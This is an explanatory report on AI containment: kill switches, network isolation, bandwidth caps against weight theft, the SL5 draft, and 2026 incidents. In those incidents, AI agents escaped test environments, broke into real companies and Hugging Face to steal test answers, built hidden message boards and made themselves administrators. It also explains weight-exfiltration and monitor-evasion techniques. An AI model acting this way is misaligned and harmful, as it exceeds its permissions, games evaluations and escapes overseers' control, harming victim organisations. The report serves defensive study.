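On 4 October, during routine maintenance, an engineer's command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explained that its systems normally check such commands, but a bug in the checking tool let this one through. Facebook had programmed its domain name (DNS) servers to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach a data centre, so they all withdrew, although they were still working. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate.

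Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but strict physical security delayed them, and the equipment inside was designed to be hard to modify. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees couldn't read company email, and couldn't get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*.

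Facebook has not explained why its out-of-band network failed. A member of NANOG (2021), a mailing list for network engineers, asked whether that network had depended on DNS. This is speculation, but the question is worth asking of any backup route. The example company should keep numerical addresses on paper, accounts on the machines themselves that work without the sign-in service, and a mechanical key for the door. It should also test the route with the normal network and sign-in service switched off, since the test may otherwise pass only because they are running.

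A thief could also get in through a backup route, so the route needs its own credentials. Its speed can be kept low because typed commands need very little capacity. At 1 megabit per second, copying the weights would take about three months.

After the repair, Facebook restored its services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers had practised restoring services in drills that took whole regions offline, but never the entire network.

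Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare mistake. That tradeoff is reasonable for repairing a social network, but five hours is far too long to wait to stop a dangerous AI system. Operators should have a faster way to stop a system than to repair it, even if that makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely.

### When the AI system is the intruder

Suppose Ruth's AI agent starts running commands nobody asked for, using credentials it found in a settings file. The recovery steps stay the same, but the intruder is now running on the company's own machines. If one of those credentials lets the agent change permissions, it can revoke Ruth's access before she revokes the agent's.

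The credentials used to stop an agent must therefore be out of the agent's reach. A password stored on a machine that the agent can read doesn't qualify, and neither does a hardware key if the agent can edit the list of keys that the control plane accepts. Ending the agent's program may not be enough either, because Kubernetes will restart it if the cluster's stored settings require it to run. In that case, Ruth has to change the settings from an account that the agent can't alter, or cut the power.

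On a rented cluster, an agent that obtained the root credential could block every way of regaining control from inside the account. Only the cloud provider could then stop the machines. The company should agree with the provider in advance on who may request a shutdown and how the provider will verify their identity, since an attacker might phone and impersonate one of them. A company that owns its machines can simply send someone to unplug the network cable.

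A stop can also happen automatically. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an automatic cut-off should disconnect by default if someone or something tampers with it. For example, a switch on the network cable could cut the connection unless it receives a signed approval every ten minutes from a computer that the agent can't reach.

Such a switch will sometimes disconnect a healthy system. If one approval in a thousand fails to arrive for innocent reasons, this will happen about once a week. Waiting for two missed approvals in a row would cut this to about once in 19 years if the failures were independent, though real failures often come in clusters. Waiting would also let a misbehaving agent continue for up to 20 minutes, which is long enough to copy the weights at full speed, so the company would still need its limit on outgoing traffic.

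### Who may give the order

The technical power to stop the system is of little use if Ruth is afraid to exercise it. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the company $50,000 and a theft of the weights costs $50 million. If a stop would prevent the theft, she should stop the system whenever she thinks the chance of a theft is above one in a thousand. Most employees would probably wait for much stronger evidence, because their colleagues will see the outage but not the theft it prevented.

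The company can reduce this hesitation by writing down the signs that justify a stop, such as an agent using a credential that nobody gave it or changing its own permissions. Any administrator on duty should be able to act on these signs without asking a manager, and should face no penalty for an honest mistake.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that the industry lacks clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers define how staff escalate a warning, rehearse that process regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

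### Copies that revocation cannot reach

Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from using the company's systems, but has no effect on a copy of its weights already running elsewhere. The company can revoke every secret the agent might have read and ask the owners of the outside machines to shut them down, but it can't be sure it knows about all of those machines.

Credentials for other organisations' systems cause a similar difficulty. When OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials on outside services in July 2026, only those services or the owners of the credentials could revoke them. An AI company should therefore know whom to call at the services its agents can reach.

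Gruetzemacher separates containment from what he calls threat neutralization. Containment takes away the computers, networks or power that the AI system needs. Neutralization removes the system itself, including inactive copies, and has to come before anyone lifts the containment, or the incident may start again. He suggests that machines restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until checks are complete. Replacing the affected equipment would give more confidence, but he doubts that anyone would do this except after an enormous disaster.

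### Plans for a wider loss of control

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 is containment within a single facility. Class 1 involves shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 involves shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could kill many people. He thinks that, without major regulation, only AI developers are likely to be able to keep a hostile system from passing beyond Class 0. If he is right, the stop procedure at the company that runs the model deserves more attention than any national plan.

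Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, and deliberate escalation against an AI system that is trying to undermine human control. The distinction makes sense in principle, but Ruth may not know which kind of incident she faces, and Gruetzemacher leaves how to tell them apart to later work. In either case, she should disconnect the system in the first few minutes.

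Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence before a government takes a measure as extreme as shutting down the power supply, but concedes that such evidence is unlikely to arrive quickly. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, studied measures with global reach that the United States could take alone at short notice. They included shutting down the internet, using specialised AI to fight the rogue system, and damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. He found that every option had significant limitations and risks. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing food supplies, medicine and power networks for a shutdown, so that leaders would be more willing to order one. These preparations would also be useful in other disasters, which makes them easier to justify than a plan that is useful only against a single, uncertain threat.

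Governments have begun to study how they would make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A company can run a smaller exercise much more often. It could start a harmless agent on a test cluster without warning, block the usual sign-in service, and time how long the administrator on duty takes to stop the agent.

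## Ways of isolating an AI system from networks

The example company's quickest useful step after finding a thief in Daniel's account was to slow its cluster's outgoing traffic. It could keep that limit permanently or remove every connection to outside networks. There are several degrees of isolation between those two choices, and each blocks some routes for data and leaves others open.

### Degrees of isolation

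Segmentation, the mildest form of isolation, splits a network into parts separated by a firewall, a device or program that passes or blocks traffic according to rules. If the office laptops are in one segment and the model servers in another, malicious software on a laptop can't connect directly to the servers. But an employee who works on the servers still has to reach them, so the rules let her workstation through, and a thief who controls that workstation can reach them too.

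An egress allowlist is a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic except to listed addresses, such as the gateway that serves customers and a site that supplies software updates. A thief then can't send the model's weights to his own server. But the firewall usually doesn't check what the data contains, so if the list includes a public code-hosting site, he can open an account there and upload the weights to it.

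A data diode is hardware that carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so even someone who has stolen the root credential can't reverse the flow.

Most network software relies on the receiver to confirm each block of data and request any that are missing. A diode blocks these replies, so the sender has to transmit the data more than once to guard against loss. If a file has 1,000 blocks and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, the whole file arrives only 37% of the time. Sending every block twice raises that to 99.9%, provided the losses are independent.

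A data diode that points inward lets the company load data and code while the weights stay inside, but the model's outputs can't reach anyone outside. A diode that points outward suits a power station, which can publish its readings without accepting commands, but it doesn't prevent the theft of weights. A company that installs one of each has rebuilt a two-way connection, and its security depends on whatever inspects the data at each crossing.

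An air-gapped system has no cable or radio link to outside networks, and people carry data to and from it on drives. Unplugging the cable isn't enough if the machine still has a working Wi-Fi card. Many people use the term loosely. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) describes data-centre operators who use air gaps to protect their facilities' controls but often cross them for reporting and maintenance, sometimes through web portals. A network with a web portal to the outside is segmented rather than air-gapped.

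The strictest degree of isolation adds shielding. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and disturbs its own power supply, and researchers have used such effects to get data out of disconnected computers. Metal enclosures and filtered power block most of this. At 1,000 bits a second, 1 terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Shielding therefore mainly protects keys and other short secrets.

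| Degree | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Direct connections from one part of the network to another | Traffic that the rules permit, and ordinary internet traffic |
| Egress allowlist | Traffic to unlisted destinations | Stolen data sent to a listed destination |
| Inward data diode | All outgoing network traffic | Anything sent in, including malicious files |
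| Air gap | All network traffic in both directions | Whatever people carry, and radiated signals |
| Air gap with shielding | Most radiated signals too | Whatever people carry |

The example company can't isolate an ordinary rented cluster more strictly than with an allowlist, because its administrators reach the control plane over the internet. For stricter isolation, the company needs its own machines or a provider that will dedicate a site to it.

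### Sandboxes and zero-trust design

A sandbox limits what a program can do on a machine. It might let an AI agent read one folder, use two processors and run a few commands. Sandboxing is separate from network isolation, since a tightly sandboxed agent may still have full internet access, and a program on an air-gapped machine may be able to read every file there. If an agent escapes through a flaw in the sandbox, it can use the whole machine, and the network limits then determine which other systems it can reach.

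Zero-trust design requires the system to check the sender's identity and permissions for every request, wherever it comes from. An employee's command gets the same checks whether she sends it from her desk or from a hotel. Designers adopted the idea because many companies checked people at the edge of the network and trusted everyone inside it, so an intruder who broke in once could move freely.

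Zero trust relies on credentials to check each request, so an attacker with a stolen session that is still valid passes the checks. An air gap stops that attacker from connecting remotely, but it does not stop a dishonest employee in the building. An isolated system should therefore check requests as strictly as a connected one, although its operators will be tempted to relax the checks.

### The network in the SL5 draft

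The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 is the most detailed public design for isolating an AI developer. It is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it considerably.

One proposed design is for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and whose models are valuable mainly for internal work. Its staff would use an "SL5 Network" with no connection to outside networks. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" would hold the most capable models and every system that reads their weights directly.

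Suppose a researcher there wants to train a model on a new dataset from outside. Under the draft, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The dataset arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for poisoned examples and for text designed to manipulate an AI system. A person reviews items that the software flags, or a sample of them.
2. The researcher writes the training code on the wider SL5 Network. AI models can write and run experiments there too, in confined environments with few privileges.
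3. The code goes through testing and receives a digital signature. The enclave's processors refuse unsigned code, and nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave.
4. Training runs in the enclave, which occupies a single building.
5. Results leave over a link whose speed the hardware limits. Anything too large for the link, such as a copy of the model for another enclave, travels on encrypted physical media.

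The enclave would be inside a shielded, windowless area without wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Staff in another city could work on the SL5 Network from an office built to the same standard. Traffic between the sites would pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so a flaw in one wouldn't expose it.

The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", which is misleading because they exchange code, questions and answers with the rest of the SL5 Network, though they have no link to the internet. An intruder on the SL5 Network therefore has a narrow path to the enclaves. The wider network also depends on encryption wherever its lines leave the buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance lines against the most capable states.

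Two other problems in the design remain unsolved. Screening can't yet reliably catch data that a skilled attacker has prepared, so the draft requires companies to isolate the data and invest in better detection. Signed code can also leak information if a compromised host machine runs approved operations in an unforeseen order. The draft suggests that the processors should enforce an approved sequence or run only larger blocks of operations, each checked as a whole.

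Thiergart and colleagues count rogue AI models as insider threats and note that many of the same defences apply, but leave measures designed specifically for such models to later versions of their draft.

### The arithmetic of a bandwidth cap

The hardware limit on outgoing traffic is the most original part of the design, because it still works if every other protection has failed. Someone with root access can lift the egress limit on the example company's rented cluster, but somebody would have to enter the building and replace equipment to speed up a link that can physically carry only 1 megabit a second.

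One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | Compressed to a quarter | Compressed to a fourteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 16 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 6.6 days |
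| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 66 days |

The last column comes from an experiment in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies need compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of computation to repair. The researchers divided a model's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, and stored only the number of the match. They repeated this on the remaining error, then retrained the restored model on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used.

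The method compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its original size. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge came from the stolen file.

A 7-billion-parameter model did worse, dropping from 70.5% to 61.2% when compressed to about a seventh of its original size, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and didn't run full tests of the restored model. A developer that stores its weights at 4 or 8 bits per parameter has already used up part of the possible saving. For 16-bit weights, compression to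 a quarter of the original size is a reasonable planning figure, but a cautious company should allow for greater compression.

A cap by itself only delays a thief, so its value depends on how likely the company is to notice him in the meantime. If the company has a 1% chance of noticing him each day, he has a 39% chance of finishing a 93-day theft unnoticed, 79% for a 23-day theft and 94% for a 6.6-day theft. To hold the 23-day theft to a 5% chance of success, the company would need about a 12% chance of noticing him each day. The same paper assumes that a careful attacker would keep the daily chance of being noticed down to 0.1%, at which even the 93-day theft would succeed 91% of the time.

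A theft may also take so long that the model is out of date before the transfer finishes. At 100 kilobits a second, transferring the uncompressed weights would take two and a half years, and the developer would probably have released a better model by then.

The bandwidth limit has to apply to the system as a whole, because a thief who uses ten links of 1 megabit a second gets 10 megabits a second. The limit also protects only large files. At 1 megabit a second, a thief can send out a 10-kilobyte file describing a new training method in less than a tenth of a second. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said such secrets are much harder to protect than weights because they may amount to a few lines of code.

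Anthropic listed egress bandwidth controls among its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that the company limits outgoing traffic to prevent the theft of a complete set of weights. Anthropic said in its announcement, excerpted on the website AI for Less Suffering, that it expected to reach limits so low that even a thief who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed. This forecast doesn't show that the limits were already low enough.

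### Internal use and public service

At about 4 bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), a link of 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. If 500 researchers each receive 20 tokens a second on average, they use about a third of that capacity. Ten thousand AI agents producing 50 tokens a second each would need 16 megabits a second, but most of those tokens may be private reasoning that nobody outside the enclave needs. If the company removes 90% of the output before it crosses the link, the agents need 1.6 megabits a second. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of trimming.

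Outbound data is much harder to cap for a public service. A service that emits a million tokens a second sends out 32 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte of weights in about 69 hours. A thief who took over the whole link would cut off every customer, which would reveal the theft. If he hid the weights in a tenth of the output, he would need 29 days, or about a week if he first compressed them to a quarter of their size.

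A thief can extract a language model's weights through its system's outputs much faster if those outputs include images. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* models a thief who controls 200,000 fake customer accounts and hides data in a tenth of the output they receive. The thief first compresses a 3.6-terabyte model 32-fold, which is more than the researchers achieved without a large loss of quality. The theft takes about 188 days if each account receives ten pages of text a day, but less than four days if each also receives one image a day. The paper suggests running the language model and the image generator on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights never send out large image files.

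A company can also check its model's answers for hidden data. The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the seed, a number that determines all of a model's random choices. A second, trusted server receives the question, the answer and the seed, and works out which tokens an uncompromised server would have picked. It can process the whole answer at once, which is faster than generating it. A thief who hides data in the answer has to change some tokens, and the changes show up as unlikely choices.

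The check can't be perfect, because identical models on different hardware make tiny rounding errors and occasionally pick different tokens. A thief can hide a little data among those differences. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic, slowing the theft at least 200-fold. The 69-hour theft would then take about 19 months, or nearly five months if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size.

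The method was tested only on models of up to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial ones. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has another machine to protect. The method can't detect a model that gives away its weights as part of its normal behaviour, because a server running the model correctly would produce the same answer.

Compressing the answers would allow a tighter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts the same small language model on both sides of the link, so the sender transmits only the information that the receiver's copy needs to correct its predictions. With small models tuned to different subjects, ordinary chat text shrank to about a tenth of its size, or under 2 bits per token. At that rate, the service that needed 32 megabits a second would fit into about 2. A thief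 who took over the whole link would then need 46 days to steal a terabyte instead of 69 hours. However, both copies have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, and the rounding errors that complicate output checking can cause a mismatch that garbles everything after it.

The paper also proposes letting the strongest model answer only yes or no. A weaker model outside the enclave drafts a solution, asks the strong model ten questions about it and revises the draft, so only ten bits leave the enclave. This fixed 23% to 72% of the weak model's errors on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that the strong model had got right.

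Those figures overstate what the strong model contributed. On a school mathematics test, the weak model fixed 19% of its errors when it answered its own questions, compared with 23% when the strong model answered them. On competition mathematics, it fixed more errors by answering its own questions. The strong model had also seen the correct solutions when it answered, which it wouldn't see in real use. Rinberg and colleagues found that a stronger questioner helped on some of the harder tests, but using one would require the company to put a stronger model outside the enclave. For now, compressing full answers looks more useful than the yes-or-no method.

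Two contributors to this work, Keri Warr and Nicholas Carlini, are at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that egress limits can work. The published code should let others repeat the tests.

### Credentials behind an air gap

An air gap makes a stolen credential much less useful. A thief abroad who tricks an employee into revealing her password can't use it to log in remotely. Nor can he get in by phoning a help desk to reset her key or by using her recovery mailbox or telephone. But the company also loses every outside service it used for signing in or recovering access.

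The sign-in service therefore has to run inside the isolated network, with its own accounts, secret store and backups. Hardware keys still work there, because the exchange needs only the key, the browser and the service, but texted codes don't. Codes from a small offline device are based on the time and usually change every 30 seconds, so if the internal clock gains a second a day and nobody corrects it, the codes will be one step out within a month.

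A cloud provider can't restore a lost root credential on an isolated system, so the operator has to keep spare keys and emergency accounts on site. The operator should also keep shares of the most important keys at a second location, in case a fire destroys the first.

When a credential is revoked, someone has to bring the revocation into the isolated system. If Ruth leaves the company, the personnel office can disable her ordinary account at once, but the isolated system still accepts her key until the update arrives. The delay averages 12 hours if staff bring updates in once a day, and three and a half days if they do so once a week. Phoning an administrator inside is faster. The company should also cancel her building pass immediately, because she can't use the account herself without entering the building. A colleague inside could still use a password she had told him, however. Credentials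 that expire every day unless an internal service renews them limit the damage if somebody forgets to pass on a revocation.

The same delay occurs when a thief steals a software supplier's signing key. The supplier can revoke the key, but air-gapped machines will accept forged updates until someone brings in the revocation notice.

When something goes wrong inside the isolated network, responders can't connect from home, and an outside specialist has to travel to the site and enter under escort. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If two people have to be present, the example company needs more than eight, before allowing for holidays and illness, and it has only five administrators.

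Narrow one-way links can help. An inward diode that carries only signed stop commands would let an administrator halt the machines from home, and a thief who stole the signing key could use it only to cause an outage. An outward diode at 10 kilobits a second can carry several short alerts a second to staff outside, but would take 25 years to transmit a terabyte.

Even that slow link could leak an encryption key in a fraction of a second. The key is of little use to a thief while the encrypted weights stay inside, but he may be able to steal a drive that a courier carries between sites. The company should therefore have a hardware security module create a new key for each drive, and allow only the module at the destination to use that key.

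Isolation also makes shared passwords tempting, because staff can assume that nobody outside can reach the machines. A new machine in the enclave may come with a local account, and if changing its password by hand takes five minutes, changing 400 of them takes about 33 hours. It is easier to give them all the same password and write it on a whiteboard. But an intruder who gets in once, perhaps through a file on a drive, can use that password on every machine, so named accounts are worth the trouble even when only ten people work there.

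### What isolation costs

Testing and signing every program before it can run in the enclave slows research. If a researcher usually fixes a bug by trying six versions of a program in an hour, and each version now needs two hours of testing and signing, the same work takes 12 hours. The SL5 draft reduces this delay by allowing freer experiments outside the enclaves, but the full delay still applies to work that needs direct access to the best model's weights, such as studying how it represents ideas internally.

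Agents that browse the web can't work behind an air gap. A company can carry in a copy of selected websites, but the copy lacks anything published since the last delivery, and an agent can't use it to place an order or fill in a form. If the company connects the agent to the web instead, it has to decide which of its models may run outside the air gap.

Software updates reach an isolated system late. If staff bring them in on the first of each month, a security fix arrives an average of about 15 days after its release. The delay matters less than on a connected system because outsiders can't reach the flaw directly, but an intruder who gets in will find more old flaws to use. More frequent deliveries shorten the delay but bring in more files for someone to screen, and each file could carry an attack.

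Isolation may make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which ordinarily exchange updates to the weights every few seconds or minutes. Sending one full update for a 1-terabyte model through a 1-megabit-per-second link takes 93 days. A courier carrying ten 20-terabyte drives on a six-hour trip moves data at an average of 74 gigabits a second, which is enough bandwidth, but each site has to wait six hours for every exchange. Thiergart and colleagues mention a method in which sites would exchange updates once a day, and describe it as speculative.

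Location is another difficulty. Thiergart said in her talk that engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre, and that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The shielded offices in the later draft would let staff stay in cities, but each office would need the same construction and guarding as the main site.

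The largest cost for a company that sells access to its models may be lost revenue. Thiergart asked whether a company at SL5 could continue serving a model. The draft provides for use inside the company, and the network it describes has no public-facing systems. To sell the same model, the company has to keep another copy on connected servers, and a thief will target that copy. An air gap protects a set of weights only while every copy stays behind one, so a company would have to reserve it for models it isn't yet selling or never intends to sell.

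## How isolation has failed, and what the 2026 incidents showed

The case for isolating an AI system is that nothing inside it can then act on the outside world, whatever credentials it holds. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. No connection joins the system to outside networks, apart from those its designers chose.
2. Nobody can turn the things that may cross, such as a software package or a written answer, into a connection.
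3. The configuration stays as designed.
4. The people who go in and out are honest and careful, and the drives they carry are clean.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, leaving aside the faint radio signals that shielding blocks. But if each premise has a 95% chance of holding for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is 81%. Making one of them certain raises that only to 86%, so a company gains little by inspecting every drive if it never checks its firewall.

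### A line that bypassed the firewall

In January 2003 Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet by itself, reached the internal network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's staff believed that a firewall protected its network, and the firewall's rules would have blocked the worm. But Kevin Poulsen reported for SecurityFocus that the worm came in through a contractor's network, whose line to the plant's business network bypassed the firewall. It disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor had been out of service for almost a year, so nobody was in danger.

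Nobody had aimed the worm at the plant. A list of approved connections can't reveal a line that nobody recorded, so the company has to look for connections itself, for example by testing whether any machine inside can reach an outside address.

### Stuxnet and the people who cross an air gap

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control systems apparently had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could travel on USB drives. The security firm Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. This suggests that the attackers infected suppliers and waited for someone to carry the program inside, perhaps unknowingly. Parts of Stuxnet also had valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so a rule that admitted only signed software might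 not have stopped it.

The air gap did make the attack harder, because the attackers couldn't rely on steering the program once it was inside. They had to learn the details of the plant's equipment beforehand and build them into the program. An AI agent that can investigate a network and make its own plans would need less of that preparation.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests to check whether its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. By 30 July, when it published its findings, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations,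 and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The environments belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. In each exercise, the model's instructions were to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions also said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

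In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target and instead broke into a real company whose website had the same name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. According to Anthropic, the models needed only basic methods, because the victims had weaknesses such as poor passwords.

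The statement about internet access failed to contain the models and also did harm, because it led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic acknowledges that three models in three different exercises are too few to show that newer models behave better.

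Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a developer who reviewed 1,000 of them would have had about a 4% chance of finding a break-in. A clean record over a few hundred tests is therefore weak evidence that an environment is closed. It is far better to have every machine in the environment try to reach an outside address, and to refuse to start the test if one succeeds. If this check took one second per run, it would have added about 39 hours across all 141,006 runs. Anthropic says that measures such as validating every internet path beforehand and monitoring the tests as they run could have prevented the incidents.

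Checking isolation once isn't enough, because configurations change. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a week to an environment that starts out closed, and each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening a path to the internet. The chance that at least one path opens within a year is 65%.

Meta and Google have also had test incidents tied to Irregular. When developers use the same evaluator, its mistakes can affect all of them, just as an outage at one sign-in service can lock out all five administrators who use it.

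### A package service with its own way out

OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that had no direct internet connection. Most of the details come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The report is the company's account of its own failure, but Hugging Face, the victim, found matching traces when it investigated.

OpenAI trained and tested its models in containers, which are walled-off environments where an agent can run programs. Agents often need software packages, and OpenAI didn't want the containers to download these from public websites, so it ran an internal service that fetched and stored them. The service could reach the internet, and many workloads signed in to it with the same credential. The containers were isolated only as long as no agent could make the service fetch or send anything other than packages.

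| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | One team saw an agent's messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Unaware |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the tests and let them continue |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the service | Responders found the compromise and revoked credentials |
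| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after tests resumed | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Unaware |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access again and moved further into OpenAI's systems | A monitoring alert led responders to stop the tests |

The trouble began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file it had no way to obtain, so it left a note in the package service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the service became a message board. The containers kept agents off each other's machines, but the agents didn't need a security flaw to communicate, because a shared credential let every workload read and write in the same place.

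The same thing happened on a larger scale in ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of its safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. The set includes 198 tests that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tests that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. A developer could reduce the pressure on its isolation by removing impossible tests and limiting how long agents keep trying, but it would then learn less about what they can do.

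### Five days in July

By the end of June, agents had exploited a flaw in the package service to give the shared credential administrator rights. They had also created their own accounts, so revoking the shared credential would no longer have cut off their access.

On 5 July, after the service had failed under the agents' traffic, OpenAI's responders took it offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. They started a rebuilt service early the next day, blocked the routes they knew about and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC that night an agent reached a public website.

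The repair had closed specific routes, but the package service could still reach the internet, and the agents found another flaw in it. OpenAI's other network controls did work. On 9 July they blocked an agent's direct attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent got around them through the package service.

The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't yet understand why the message board mattered. On 8 July, agents built a new one using a different part of the service. Their model had been in training while the first board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded such behaviour. Replacing a server removes a thief's programs but not what a model has learned, so the company would have had to retrain the model or stop running it.

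Separate credentials would have made the first message board harder to build and the agents easier to trace. But they would probably not have prevented the July escape, which came after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads. The greater mistake was letting untrusted agents use a service that could connect to the outside. The example company could instead fill a package library once a day through an inward data diode. An agent that took over the library would then have no way out, though researchers would sometimes have to wait a day for a new package.

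### From exposed credentials to Hugging Face

Once outside, the agents looked for the answers to their tests. Several inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might have them. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board for others to use. Agents had already used other exposed Hugging Face credentials during training in May, which was another chance to spot the danger.

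The agents started from ordinary user accounts, which shouldn't give anyone control of the platform, and exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. They ran programs on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on the first machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, messaging system and private network. They used the network credential to connect an outside machine to the private network and get past the restrictions on Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face's isolation therefore also failed once the agents had a credential that its network accepted.

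Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's investigation, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The investigators concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests. The agents could have done far more damage with the access they had, so the harm was limited more by what they were looking for than by the defences.

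### How OpenAI learned of the link

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion through an alert about different activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that the package service used to sign its administrator tokens, and had left copies of key material in storage that anyone on the network could read. Nobody replaced the signing key, because nobody knew about the theft. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key material and made themselves administrators. They then read 956 secrets from a secret store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If this second group had not set off an alarm, OpenAI might have taken much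 longer to discover what the first agents had done outside the company.

Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. With that many footholds, responders could easily have missed one, so OpenAI was right to rebuild the whole compromised cluster as well.

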